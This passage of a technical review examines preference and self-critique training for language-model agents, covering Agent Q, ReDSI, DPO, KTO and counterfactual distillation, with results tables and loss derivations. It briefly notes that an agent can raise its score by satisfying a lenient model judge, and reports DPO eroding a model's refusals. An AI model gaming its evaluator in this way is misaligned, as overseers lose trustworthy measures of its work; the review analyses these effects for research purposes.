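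| Or on pairs of actions, using search and critic (Agent Q) | 81.7 |
| Trained on successful attempts, with search during use | 84.3 |
| Agent Q, with search during use | 95.4 |

Imitating successful attempts accounts for 48.6 of the 63.1 points between the base model and Agent Q without search. That step alone was enough to beat GPT-4o, which scored 62.6% without any training on the task. Training on pairs of single actions worked better than training on pairs of whole attempts, which fits the argument that training on whole-attempt pairs penalizes good steps. Adding the critic to the search values raised the score by 6.5 points, about a tenth of the total improvement.

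Those 6.5 points are the most direct evidence in the paper that a model's judgement of its own proposals can improve training. They measure what the critic adds to an outcome check. No version used the critic's ranking alone, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would have learned without the search values. Putta and colleagues report no spread across runs. If the test used 200 bookings, a difference of this size would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If it used 1,000, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors.

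*EOY Team and Business Updates*, from Agent Q's developer MultiOn, describes the rise from 18.6% to 81.7% as a "340% jump" after one day of autonomous data collection. The percentage is correct, but the announcement omits the model that reached 67.2% by imitating successful attempts. That imitation produced most of the improvement, which a reader could easily credit to the search, the critic and the preference training.

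Search during use also had a larger effect than preference training. The model trained only on successes reached 84.3% when it could search before settling on a booking, more than Agent Q achieved without search. Preference training still helped, since combining it with search gave the highest score. But an agent that searches makes several attempts at each task, and Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes made during search may be hard to reverse when the agent is sending emails or making payments.

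### How far to trust the judge

OpenTable provided no signal of whether a booking matched the request. The researchers therefore used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to check whether the agent had set the right date, time and party size, entered the user's details and completed the reservation. Agent Q thus depended on another company's model to check outcomes, separate from the critic that ranked its actions.

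*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) lists Agent Q among several methods whose developers took the agent's later improvement as evidence that the judge worked, without measuring the judge's quality directly. That evidence is weaker when a model also judges the final test, because an agent can score higher by getting better at satisfying the judge.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 such language-model judges by comparing their verdicts with expert labels on 1,302 attempts by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed were failures. One judge had a precision of 67.6% using much the same information as Agent Q's judge, a record of the agent's actions and the final screenshot. Its precision was 96.4% on basic workplace tasks and 59.3% on more complex ones that required planning. A restaurant booking with four fixed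 criteria is probably closer to the basic tasks.

Fixed rules are also an incomplete solution. The benchmarks' official rules had higher precision (83.8%) but identified only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. A training method that relies on such rules would therefore discard many good attempts and could label good actions as rejected.

A judge can also look reliable in one test and do badly in another. The judge from WebVoyager, an earlier web-agent project, agreed with people on 85.3% of attempts in its original evaluation. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested it on a new set of attempts. It passed at least 45% of the failed attempts, while their own verifier passed almost none. Their verifier writes the success criteria before seeing the attempt, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to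 each one. It also uses a newer model than the WebVoyager judge, so the design may not explain all of the improvement.

Agent Q's judge was probably less lenient than WebVoyager's, at least when judging the base model. GPT-4V passed 18.6% of the base model's attempts, so it can't have passed much more than 18.6% of the failures. If it passed the trained agent's failures at that rate and accepted every real success, the measured 81.7% would mean a true success rate of about 77.5%. The error could be larger, because a trained agent's failures look more like successes. For example, a booking with one wrong detail is harder to reject than an attempt that never reaches the restaurant's page.

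### A small gain on WebShop

WebShop, the simulated store, scores each purchase with a program, so its results do not depend on GPT-4V. Putta and colleagues trained a different open-weight model for it. The model's success rate was 28.6% before training and 31.3% after imitating successful attempts. Agent Q, which trains on pairs of actions, did only 0.9 points better than DPO on whole attempts.

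The paper gives two figures for the DPO result, 37.5% in a figure caption and 40.6% in the text. This 3.1-point discrepancy is more than three times the gain from Agent Q's training, so WebShop provides almost no evidence that the critic and the search values improved the pairs. The gain may be small because WebShop tasks are shorter, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 13.9 on OpenTable, so training on whole-attempt pairs penalizes fewer good steps.

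Search during use raised Agent Q's score on WebShop to 50.5%, slightly above the human average of 50.0%. The untrained model reached 48.4% with the same search, so here too most of the improvement came from letting the agent try several possibilities.

Smaller models have since done much better through online reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps making new attempts as its weights change. *TAPO* reports a 77.9% success rate on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports about 79% with only 1.5 billion parameters. The base models and training setups differ, so these results do not isolate the effect of online training, but Agent Q's scores are now well below what trained agents can achieve on this benchmark.

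Later work still compares branches from the same point. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds trees of attempts during online training and gives each branch credit relative to the other branches in its tree. The paper proves that, under a simplifying assumption about how winning and losing branches are related, this changes the weights in the same direction as DPO on pairs of single actions, but by different amounts. The online method compares branches by their results, so it doesn't need a critic to rank them.

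### ReDSI: a larger model labels every step

*Reflection-Driven Self-Improving Language Model Agents for Adaptive RAN Slicing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the developers of CSO, applies reflection to a task with no clear moment of success. A radio access network (RAN) connects phones to the rest of a mobile network. Slicing divides its radio spectrum among groups of users with different needs. In the simulation, one group has 20 users who each send 0.5 megabits per second and need delays below 10 milliseconds. The other has four users who each send 2 megabits per second and can tolerate delays of up to 50 milliseconds.

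Every 100 milliseconds, the agent decides how many blocks of spectrum to allocate. It receives the previous allocation, arriving traffic, queue growth, the amount of dropped data and spectral efficiency, which is how much data the network carries for the spectrum it uses. It has to keep efficiency high and delays within the promised limits while changing the allocation as rarely as possible, because each change, or reconfiguration, creates extra work for the network.

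These aims conflict. Keeping the same allocation avoids a reconfiguration but may leave too little spectrum for a sudden rise in traffic. A reinforcement-learning method usually combines such aims into one score, and the developer has to choose how much each counts. To avoid tuning that score, Li and colleagues have a language model judge the decisions in words.

The actor is Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It first controls the network for 300 steps, or 30 seconds of simulated time. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, acts as the reflector. It reads the whole trajectory, labels each decision as good or bad, and suggests a better action for each bad one. Because it has the whole trajectory, it can detect, for example, that the actor raised the allocation and lowered it again moments later.

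The program then returns to the recorded situations where the actor chose badly and samples new actions from the actor. A new action counts as good only if it matches the reflector's suggestion exactly. The labelled decisions and new actions form the training data for KTO, a method that uses single outputs marked good or bad and does not require pairs. Li and colleagues repeat the sampling and training six times with the same trajectory.

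Sampling again helps because an actor that chose badly once may choose well on another try in the same situation. Training can then make that good response more frequent. But the exact-match rule can be too strict when the action is a number. If the reflector suggests 34 blocks, a sample of 33 does not count as good, even if it would work equally well.

Li and colleagues call the resampling stage a rollout, a word that usually means running an agent in its environment. Here the actor only writes new answers to recorded situations, and the program never carries them out. Suppose that at step 40 the reflector advises against increasing the allocation, to avoid a reconfiguration. In the recorded run, the actor did increase it, and the extra spectrum cleared the queue. Without the increase, the queue might have grown until users' data arrived late at step 45, but the recorded run cannot show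 whether this would have happened. The reflector has to predict the effect of its advice, and training treats that prediction as correct.

This saves simulation time, but the simulator was available and could have been used to test the suggestions. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Driven Self-Optimization 6G Agentic AI RAN via Simulation-in-the-Loop Workflows*, propose such testing for radio-network agents, so that an agent can check its decisions by experiment and learn from the results. In ReDSI, even a short test of each suggestion could have exposed some of the bad advice. A longer test would catch delayed effects better, but would use more of the simulation time that Li and colleagues wanted to save.

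During the six rounds of training, the scores that KTO assigns to good and bad outputs moved towards zero. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the actor had learned most of what it could from the trajectory. The scores measure changes in the probabilities of the labelled outputs, so they can show that the labels have less and less effect on the actor. Judging whether the suggestions were good for the network requires results from the trained actor controlling the simulation.

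### ReDSI compared with Reflexion

Li and colleagues compare ReDSI with a version of Reflexion that uses the same two models. Qwen3-4B controls the network, and DeepSeek-R1 evaluates the run and writes reflections that go into Qwen3-4B's prompt. Each method learns from one 300-step trajectory. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gave only averages. The October revision adds the spread over five runs of each method.

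| Measure | Reflexion | ReDSI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reconfigurations | 29.45 ± 9.26 | 21.09 ± 6.59 |
| Service violations | 8.63 ± 5.25 | 8.56 ± 3.76 |
| Spectral efficiency | 5.29 ± 0.04 | 5.35 ± 0.07 |
| Overall return | 25,314.69 | 25,702.2 |

The largest difference is in reconfigurations, which ReDSI reduced by 28.4%, but their number varied widely from run to run. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference of 8.4 reconfigurations is about 1.6 times its standard error, and Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.14. A real benefit is plausible, but five runs are too few to rule out chance. Service violations are practically identical, and the small difference in efficiency is also uncertain.

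The overall return, which the March version called utility, combines the three measures. ReDSI's return was about 1.5% higher, but the paper gives no spread for it. The formula gives efficiency a weight of 5 and subtracts 5 for a reconfiguration and 100 for a service violation. Avoiding one violation is worth as much as avoiding 20 reconfigurations, so reconfigurations, the measure on which ReDSI improved most, have little effect on the return. An operator with more reason to avoid reconfigurations might value the same result much more highly.

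In a separate comparison, the trained actor made about 33% fewer reconfigurations than the same actor before training. Given ReDSI's average of 21.1, the untrained actor would have made about 31, close to Reflexion's 29.5. The written reflections therefore seem to have made little difference in this setting. Li and colleagues suggest that long interaction histories made it hard for Reflexion's evaluator to extract a useful strategy, and that most of Reflexion's performance came from what Qwen3-4B could already do.

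ReDSI may have gained from the form of the feedback as well as from training. It received a label for every step and a specific alternative for each bad one, while Reflexion's actor received written reflections. Li and colleagues could separate the two effects by putting the same step-by-step suggestions in the untrained actor's prompt. If that actor made as few reconfigurations as the trained one, most of the benefit would have come from better feedback. If it still made about 30, the case for changing the weights would be much stronger.

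ReDSI also achieved a higher return than three conventional reinforcement-learning methods, the best of which was DQN at 22,519.1. PPO had 2.0 service violations but changed the allocation 51.4 times. SAC had the highest efficiency, 5.75, but 60.0 violations. These three methods each trained on 480,000 simulated steps, compared with 300 for ReDSI.

The gap in training steps is large, but it doesn't account for what the language models had learned before the experiment. Qwen3-4B could already control the network reasonably well from a written description of the task, and DeepSeek-R1 could judge the decisions. The conventional methods started with no such knowledge, and they may also have been poorly tuned. All three trained directly on the return but ended with a lower return than Reflexion, whose actor never trained on it. SAC's violations also increased rapidly during training, although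 each one carried a heavy penalty.

### Whether these agents improved themselves

Li and colleagues describe ReDSI as a self-improving agent, and the system as a whole does improve with little new experience and no human labels. But DeepSeek-R1, not the Qwen3-4B model being trained, finds the mistakes and proposes the corrections. The training therefore transfers some of the larger model's judgement to the smaller one. That can be useful for an operator who needs a small, fast controller, but it doesn't show that a model can teach itself from its own criticism.

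None of the experiments uses Qwen3-4B as its own reflector, so they don't show how much of the improvement depends on the larger model. CSO lost about half its gain when the agent's own alternatives replaced Claude's. ReDSI might lose more because it has no outcome check to filter out a weaker reflector's bad suggestions.

Agent Q can more reasonably be called self-improving, because its critic and agent started as the same model. But it also relied on search to show which actions led to bookings, and on GPT-4V to judge whether those bookings were correct. Sharing a base model can also give the critic the same blind spots as the agent, and the search could reduce that risk only where some attempts succeeded.

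Agent Q's model can work without the critic after training, as the 81.7% result shows. But ReDSI's trained actor still reads a short history with reflections on its recent steps, so its results measure the combined effect of the changed weights and the text in the prompt. Li and colleagues do not report how the trained actor performs without that text.

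## What preference training does to the weights

Training on a preference pair $(h, a^+, a^-)$ widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen action $a^+$ and the rejected action $a^-$. The gap can widen even while the chosen action becomes less likely, which causes many of the problems in this kind of training.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify an older procedure, in which developers trained a separate model to score outputs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO trains on the pairs directly. For one pair, the loss is

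$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually from just before training. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed one action's probability. It is zero if the probability is unchanged and negative if the action has become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta$ times this logarithm the implicit reward, $\hat r$. The margin is the chosen action's reward minus the rejected action's, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

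An action's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For an agent, the sum should cover only the tokens that the agent wrote. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out all text from the environment, since the agent does not control what a customer types or a tool returns.

The gradient shows how a training step changes the model:

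$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a^-)-\hat r(a^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid h)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid h)\big]$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen action up and that of the rejected action down. The factor in front of the brackets sets the strength of the push. It starts at half of $\beta$, rises towards $\beta$ if the model comes to favour the rejected action, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

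### When the chosen action becomes less likely

Suppose the airline agent trains on a pair in which looking up the booking is preferred to cancelling it, with $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probability of the lookup falls from −8 to −9, and that of the cancellation falls from −7 to −14. Values this low are normal because each covers the exact wording of a whole action. The rewards are −0.1 for the lookup and −0.7 for the cancellation, so the margin is 0.6. The loss falls from $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$ to $-\log\sigma(0.6) = 0.437$, even though the lookup is now only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, as likely as before.

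The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. The gradient pushes the lookup's probability up, but the same weights produce both actions. When two tool calls share a format and booking reference, making one less likely can make the other less likely too. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on test data and finds that chosen and rejected responses both become much less likely. It identifies the similarity between the two responses as an important cause.

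The lost probability has to go to other actions. It may go to the same lookup in slightly different words, which does no harm, or to something in neither half of the pair, such as promising a refund without checking the booking. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss likelihood displacement, and describes it as catastrophic when the probability moves to responses much worse than the chosen one.

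In a very small experiment, DPO training on a single prompt made the preferred answer less likely. The prompt asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place.

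Their explanation is geometric. A model scores each possible next word by comparing the word's vector with an internal vector for the context. Training on the first pair moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction largely cancels the negative meaning the two words share, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or even opposite word.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the sums of the internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, their score is

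$$\langle s^+, s^-\rangle - \lVert s^+\rVert^2$$

and a higher score means a greater risk of displacement. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs that preferred one response to another. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

This is a problem for agents because the two actions in a sound pair must share a history and format, which also makes them alike. However, measures based on shared words did not identify the harmful pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiments, while the internal score did. A developer could compute that score for each pair before training and drop the worst pairs.

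A fall in the chosen action's probability is sometimes desirable. If the chosen action is only the better of two poor ones, such as a near-miss preferred to a worse failure, a well-trained agent should take both less often.

### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy is to add a term that penalises any fall in the chosen action's probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a^+\mid h)$$

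The added term trains the model to imitate the chosen action, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the lookup example, the DPO part of the loss falls by 0.256 while the added term rises by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.256, the total loss rises, so training no longer rewards that change.

The right weight depends on whether the developer sums the likelihood term over tokens or averages it, because averaging weakens the protection that a given weight provides. Tajwar and colleagues use a weight of 1.0, but they average the likelihood term over the agent's tokens and sum the DPO term. If the lookup call has 20 tokens, averaging shrinks the penalty in the example from 1.0 to 0.05, which is too little to outweigh the gain of 0.256.

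Chen and Yuille tested the likelihood term by removing it from Agentic-DPO. On StableToolBench, the accuracy of their 2-billion-parameter model fell from 90.9% to 72.5%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from another family fell from 76.5% to 62.5%. Imitation alone, with the same varied formats, reached 83.4% and 72.4%. Preference training therefore improved on imitation by 7.5 and 4.1 points with the term, but did about 10 points worse than imitation when the term was removed. Chen and Yuille give the likelihood term most of the influence, estimating that the preference term's initial push is about ten times weaker.

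Adding a likelihood term does not remove the cause of displacement. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering out the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the loss of refusals better than adding the term did. Adding the term also makes sense only if the chosen action is worth copying, which is doubtful when the action is a near-miss or an untested suggestion from a critic.

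### KTO: labels without pairs

DPO needs two actions from the same history, and an agent often has only one. If it has cancelled a booking in a live system, nobody can go back and see where a lookup would have led, but a critic can still label the cancellation as bad. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, learns from such single labels. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss for one example as

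$$\ell(h,a)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big) & \text{if } a \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if } a \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

where $r = \log\,[\pi_\theta(a\mid h)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)]$ is the change in the action's log-probability, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for good and bad examples. The reference point $z_0$ stands for how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. To estimate it cheaply, Ethayarajh and colleagues match each history in a batch with an action from a different history, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

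The reference point $z_0$ discourages training from making an action more likely regardless of the situation. Suppose the airline agent becomes more likely to look up a booking after every history, including one in which a customer only asks about baggage. The probability of the labelled lookup rises, but so do the probabilities of the mismatched lookups, and $z_0$ rises with them. To reduce the loss, the agent has to look up the booking more often specifically in the situation where the label applies.

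KTO scores each action separately, but it doesn't rule out the trade in the earlier example. With $z_0 = 0$ and both weights at 1, the loss on the lookup rises from 0.5 to 0.525, while the loss on the cancellation falls from 0.5 to 0.332, so the total loss still falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the probabilities of good and bad examples both decline if the learning rate is too high.

KTO suits an agent whose labels are unbalanced as well as unpaired. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the loss weights so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. When they discarded 90% of the good examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs.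 Across models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO. Those experiments used single replies, so they don't show whether KTO would do as well on an agent's actions.

The radio-network controller ReDSI has this kind of data because every resampled action that doesn't match the reflector's suggestion counts as another bad example. The first version of the work, *Adaptive RAN Slicing Control via Reward-Free Self-Finetuning Agents* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), weights each class by the size of the larger class divided by the size of that class. With 60 good and 240 bad examples, each good example would count four times as much as a bad one, making the ratio exactly 1, the low end of the recommended range.

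KTO and DPO also differ in how they weight examples that the model fits poorly. If training on other examples has made an action labeled good much less likely, KTO gives that example almost no weight, whereas DPO gives a pair with a large negative margin close to the maximum weight. Ignoring such examples helps if their labels are wrong, but it can also prevent the model from learning rare and difficult lessons.

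### The policy that DPO aims for

The DPO loss comes from a formula for the best policy. Suppose $Q(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and the aim is to choose valuable actions while staying close to the reference model, with $\beta$ setting the cost of moving away. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid h)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\big(Q(h,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(h)}$$

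where $Z(h)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, because the possible actions are too many. But taking logarithms and subtracting one action from another removes it:

$$Q(h,a^+)-Q(h,a^-)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid h)}$$

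The right-hand side is DPO's margin. $Z(h)$ cancels only because both actions follow the same history, which is a mathematical reason to require a shared history in every pair.

Putta and colleagues use this result to justify how Agent Q builds its pairs. By their theorem, if $a^+$ is labelled as preferred to $a^-$ with probability $\sigma(Q(h,a^+)-Q(h,a^-))$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is $\pi^*$, the same policy that reinforcement learning is meant to find.

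Suppose the airline agent looks up the booking with probability 0.3 and cancels at once with probability 0.7. The lookup has a value of 0.8 and the cancellation 0.5, with $\beta = 0.1$. The difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a lookup by $e^3$, about 20, which raises its probability to 0.90. If a critic has swapped the two values, the probability of a lookup falls to 0.02.

The formula contains only the reference model and $Q$, so training passes any errors in $Q$ on to the agent. An error of size $\varepsilon$ in the difference between two actions' values multiplies the odds of choosing one over the other by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. In Agent Q, part of $Q$ is the critic's ranking, so perfect optimisation would reproduce the critic's mistakes. A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of these errors, but the agent also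 learns less from correct values.

Agent Q's labels do not quite meet the theorem's condition. If two actions differ in value by 0.45, the condition requires the better one to win about 61% of comparisons. In Agent Q, the better action wins every time, as long as the difference exceeds the threshold. The labels therefore show which action is better but not by how much, and DPO can keep reducing the loss by widening the margin without limit. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps determine how wide the margin gets.

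### DPO on top of prompt guidance

Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent with standard DPO, without a likelihood term, and tested it on all 375 tasks of tau2-bench. The agent already had a planning prompt from a system called ToolGraph. ToolGraph also samples up to three candidate actions at a time and picks the highest-scoring one, so its effect does not come from the prompt alone.

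| Domain (tasks) | Baseline | With ToolGraph | With ToolGraph and DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline (50) | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| Retail (114) | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Banking (97) | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| All, including telecom (375) | 0.304 | 0.338 | 0.355 |

The score on the 114 telecom tasks stayed between 0.465 and 0.480 throughout. Prompt guidance raised the mean reward by 0.034, and DPO added 0.017, equivalent to solving about six more tasks. In airline and retail together, DPO improved 40 tasks and made 25 worse. A sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08.

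Even that may be too favorable, because Tang built the pairs from attempts at the test tasks and chose the final model from 16 training configurations after running each on the full benchmark. The best of 16 will tend to look better than it is. The baseline is a single run, and Tang gives no error bars.

The comparison between configurations is more informative, because it shows the chosen action's probability falling in a real agent. Tang gives details for three of them:

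| Training steps | Learning rate | Chosen reward | Margin | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 0.000005 | +0.03 | 2.83 | Best overall reward |
| 150 | 0.000005 | −0.28 | 3.93 | Banking fell to 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.000008 | −1.16 | 5.05 | Airline and retail collapsed |

Tang defines the chosen reward as the change in log-probability, without the factor $\beta$. By that definition, a typical chosen action in the worst of the three configurations was 31% as likely after training as before. Yet this configuration had the largest margin and ranked the most pairs correctly (94%, compared with 93% for the best configuration), so a developer who watched only those two measures would have picked it. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found that a positive chosen reward was a better sign of success than either measure.

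This doesn't prove that the falling probability caused the collapse. The failed configurations also trained for longer, and one used a higher learning rate. Either difference could have damaged the agent in other ways. But the chosen reward takes almost no effort to record, and it gave a warning of the collapse that the margin did not.

Every probability in the DPO loss depends on the text before the action, so a good margin under a bare prompt does not guarantee a good margin under a longer one, where the reference model may already behave differently. Tang's earlier adapter was trained on pairs that lacked the planning prompt, and Tang attributes its drop in reward to that mismatch. But the later version also improved the graph behind ToolGraph and filtered the pairs, so the recovery cannot be attributed to the matching prompt alone.

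### Old pairs and repeated rounds

Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure draws both responses in each pair from the reference model, so the pairs reflect what the model does when training starts and go out of date as the weights change. In the lookup example, the cancellation's log-probability ends at −14, so the agent would write that exact call about once in 1.2 million attempts. Training on the pair still pushes that log-probability down, at about 70% of the initial strength. Meanwhile, the agent may have started making a new mistake that no pair covers.

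Preference pairs can also be too far from the model when training starts. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web. They shortened its recorded runs in several ways, then built pairs with the shortened run as chosen and the original as rejected. For one method, they used a language model to select which steps to delete. For the others, they removed or merged steps using a graph of which results each step had used.

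Training on the pairs from the deletion method diverged when it started from a model that had imitated the original runs, and the resulting agent overran its context window. The loss included a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5, but this did not prevent the failure. The other five sets of pairs trained without this problem. When Chen and colleagues started instead from a model that had imitated the runs with deleted steps, the deletion pairs raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, from 44.3% to 45.9%.

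They conclude that the pairs had pushed the first model too far from what it knew. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the failed training run used each pair about once, while the others used theirs three or four times. Flaws in the chosen runs may have contributed. Deleting steps sometimes removed the source of a fact that the answer still cited, and training the model only to imitate these runs gave lower accuracy than doing the same with the originals (44.3% against 48.4%). In that case, the likelihood term would have pulled the model towards flawed examples.

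A developer can reduce the drift by training in rounds, with the current agent producing new attempts and new pairs each time. Agent Q's algorithm collects new search results in every round and resets the reference to the current model. Putta and colleagues also store each action's probability when the agent produces it and use it in the loss. They therefore don't need to keep a reference model in memory, and each pair's reference probabilities come from the model that generated it. Tajwar and colleagues trained for three rounds on the guessing game twenty questions, each time using the previous round's model as the reference.

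In each round, Chen and Yuille sample new rejected actions from the current agent but keep the expert's histories and the original reference model. Their 9-billion-parameter model reached its best result after one round, while the 2-billion-parameter model improved over several rounds before it began to overfit. Because the histories never change, the method cannot cover situations that only the agent's own mistakes would create. ReDSI has the same limit, since all six of its rounds return to one recorded run.

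The choice of reference also affects how to read the training curves. In ReDSI, the rewards for good and bad actions moved towards zero over the six rounds. If the reference is reset each round, then each round changed the actor less than the one before. If it remains the original model, then the actor drifted back to its original behaviour on those examples. Li and colleagues describe the reference as typically the original model, but the trained actor made a third fewer reconfigurations than the untrained one, which fits a reset better.

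Resetting the reference has a cost that the formula for the best policy makes visible. If each of three rounds reaches its optimum and the next round starts from there, the result is

$$\pi_3(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_1(h,a)+Q_2(h,a)+Q_3(h,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ are the values used in the three rounds. Random errors in the values partly cancel in the sum, but an error that recurs in every round adds up. If a critic overrates immediate cancellation by 0.1 each time, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of that action grow by a factor of 2.7 in the first round and about 20 after three. Keeping the original model as the reference prevents this accumulation, but it also limits how far correct values can move the agent.

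## Training on self-critique without rejected actions

DPO and KTO train an agent partly on examples of what it should not do, but a developer can also use a critique to train an agent without such examples. Suppose the airline agent has cancelled a protected ticket and then written that it should have looked up the booking first. The developer can let the agent choose again with this advice in its prompt, then train it to imitate the lookup. Another option is to train the agent to give each word the same probability without the advice as it does with the advice. The developer can also train the agent only to write the critique, in the hope that learning to explain the mistake will stop the agent from repeating it.

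### Imitating the corrected action

Two earlier methods trained agents to imitate corrections made with outside help. In Re-ReST (2024), a reflector model rewrote an agent's failed attempts using feedback from the environment, and the successful rewrites joined the training data. According to *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), Agent-R (2025) finds the first step where the agent departs from an expert's run. It then combines the agent's faulty beginning, a reflection, the expert's correction and the expert's remaining steps into one run for the agent to imitate. This teaches the agent to recover from a mistake, but the correct actions come from the expert.

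In *Counterfactual Distillation*, the agent reflects on its own attempt every few steps and whenever the attempt fails. It names a step $t^*$ that it should have taken differently and writes a short lesson $\kappa$. The program then resets the environment, replays the original actions up to that step and adds the lesson to the prompt. The agent chooses a new action $a'$ and continues from there. Each reflection can start another branch, so a single task can produce a tree of attempts.

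For training, the program deletes the lesson and teaches the agent to choose the new action from the original history:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid h_{t^*})\big]$$

A second term, called rehearsal, imitates every action in successful attempts, so that the agent does not lose skills it already has:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reh}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big]$$

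The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reh}}$, where the developer sets the weight $w$. It does not include the action that the agent originally took. It also does not depend on whether the new action $a'$ worked, because the published algorithm stores every $a'$, including those whose branches fail. By contrast, Dong and colleagues keep a correction in Agent-Reflex only if a verifier finds that the task now succeeds.

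The main experiments started from models already trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the comparison with ACE, the same models received a playbook, so both methods started from identical weights. Each cell below gives Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, followed by Pass@128, the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts.

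| Benchmark and model | GRPO (%) | With ACE playbook (%) | With Counterfactual Distillation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5 / 85.4 | 68.7 / 86.8 | 66.5 / 89.2 |
| WebShop, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 / 79.4 | 54.4 / 79.8 | 56.3 / 83.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 / 91.4 | 66.3 / 89.6 | 67.5 / 94.3 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 / 94.3 | 70.3 / 92.5 | 71.8 / 96.4 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 / 57.3 | 28.5 / 50.0 | 27.9 / 62.0 |
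| ScienceWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3 / 56.0 | 25.3 / 57.3 | 22.7 / 59.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 / 68.0 | 61.3 / 70.8 | 64.6 / 78.4 |
| Sokoban, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4 / 73.4 | 60.8 / 73.2 | 62.0 / 77.2 |

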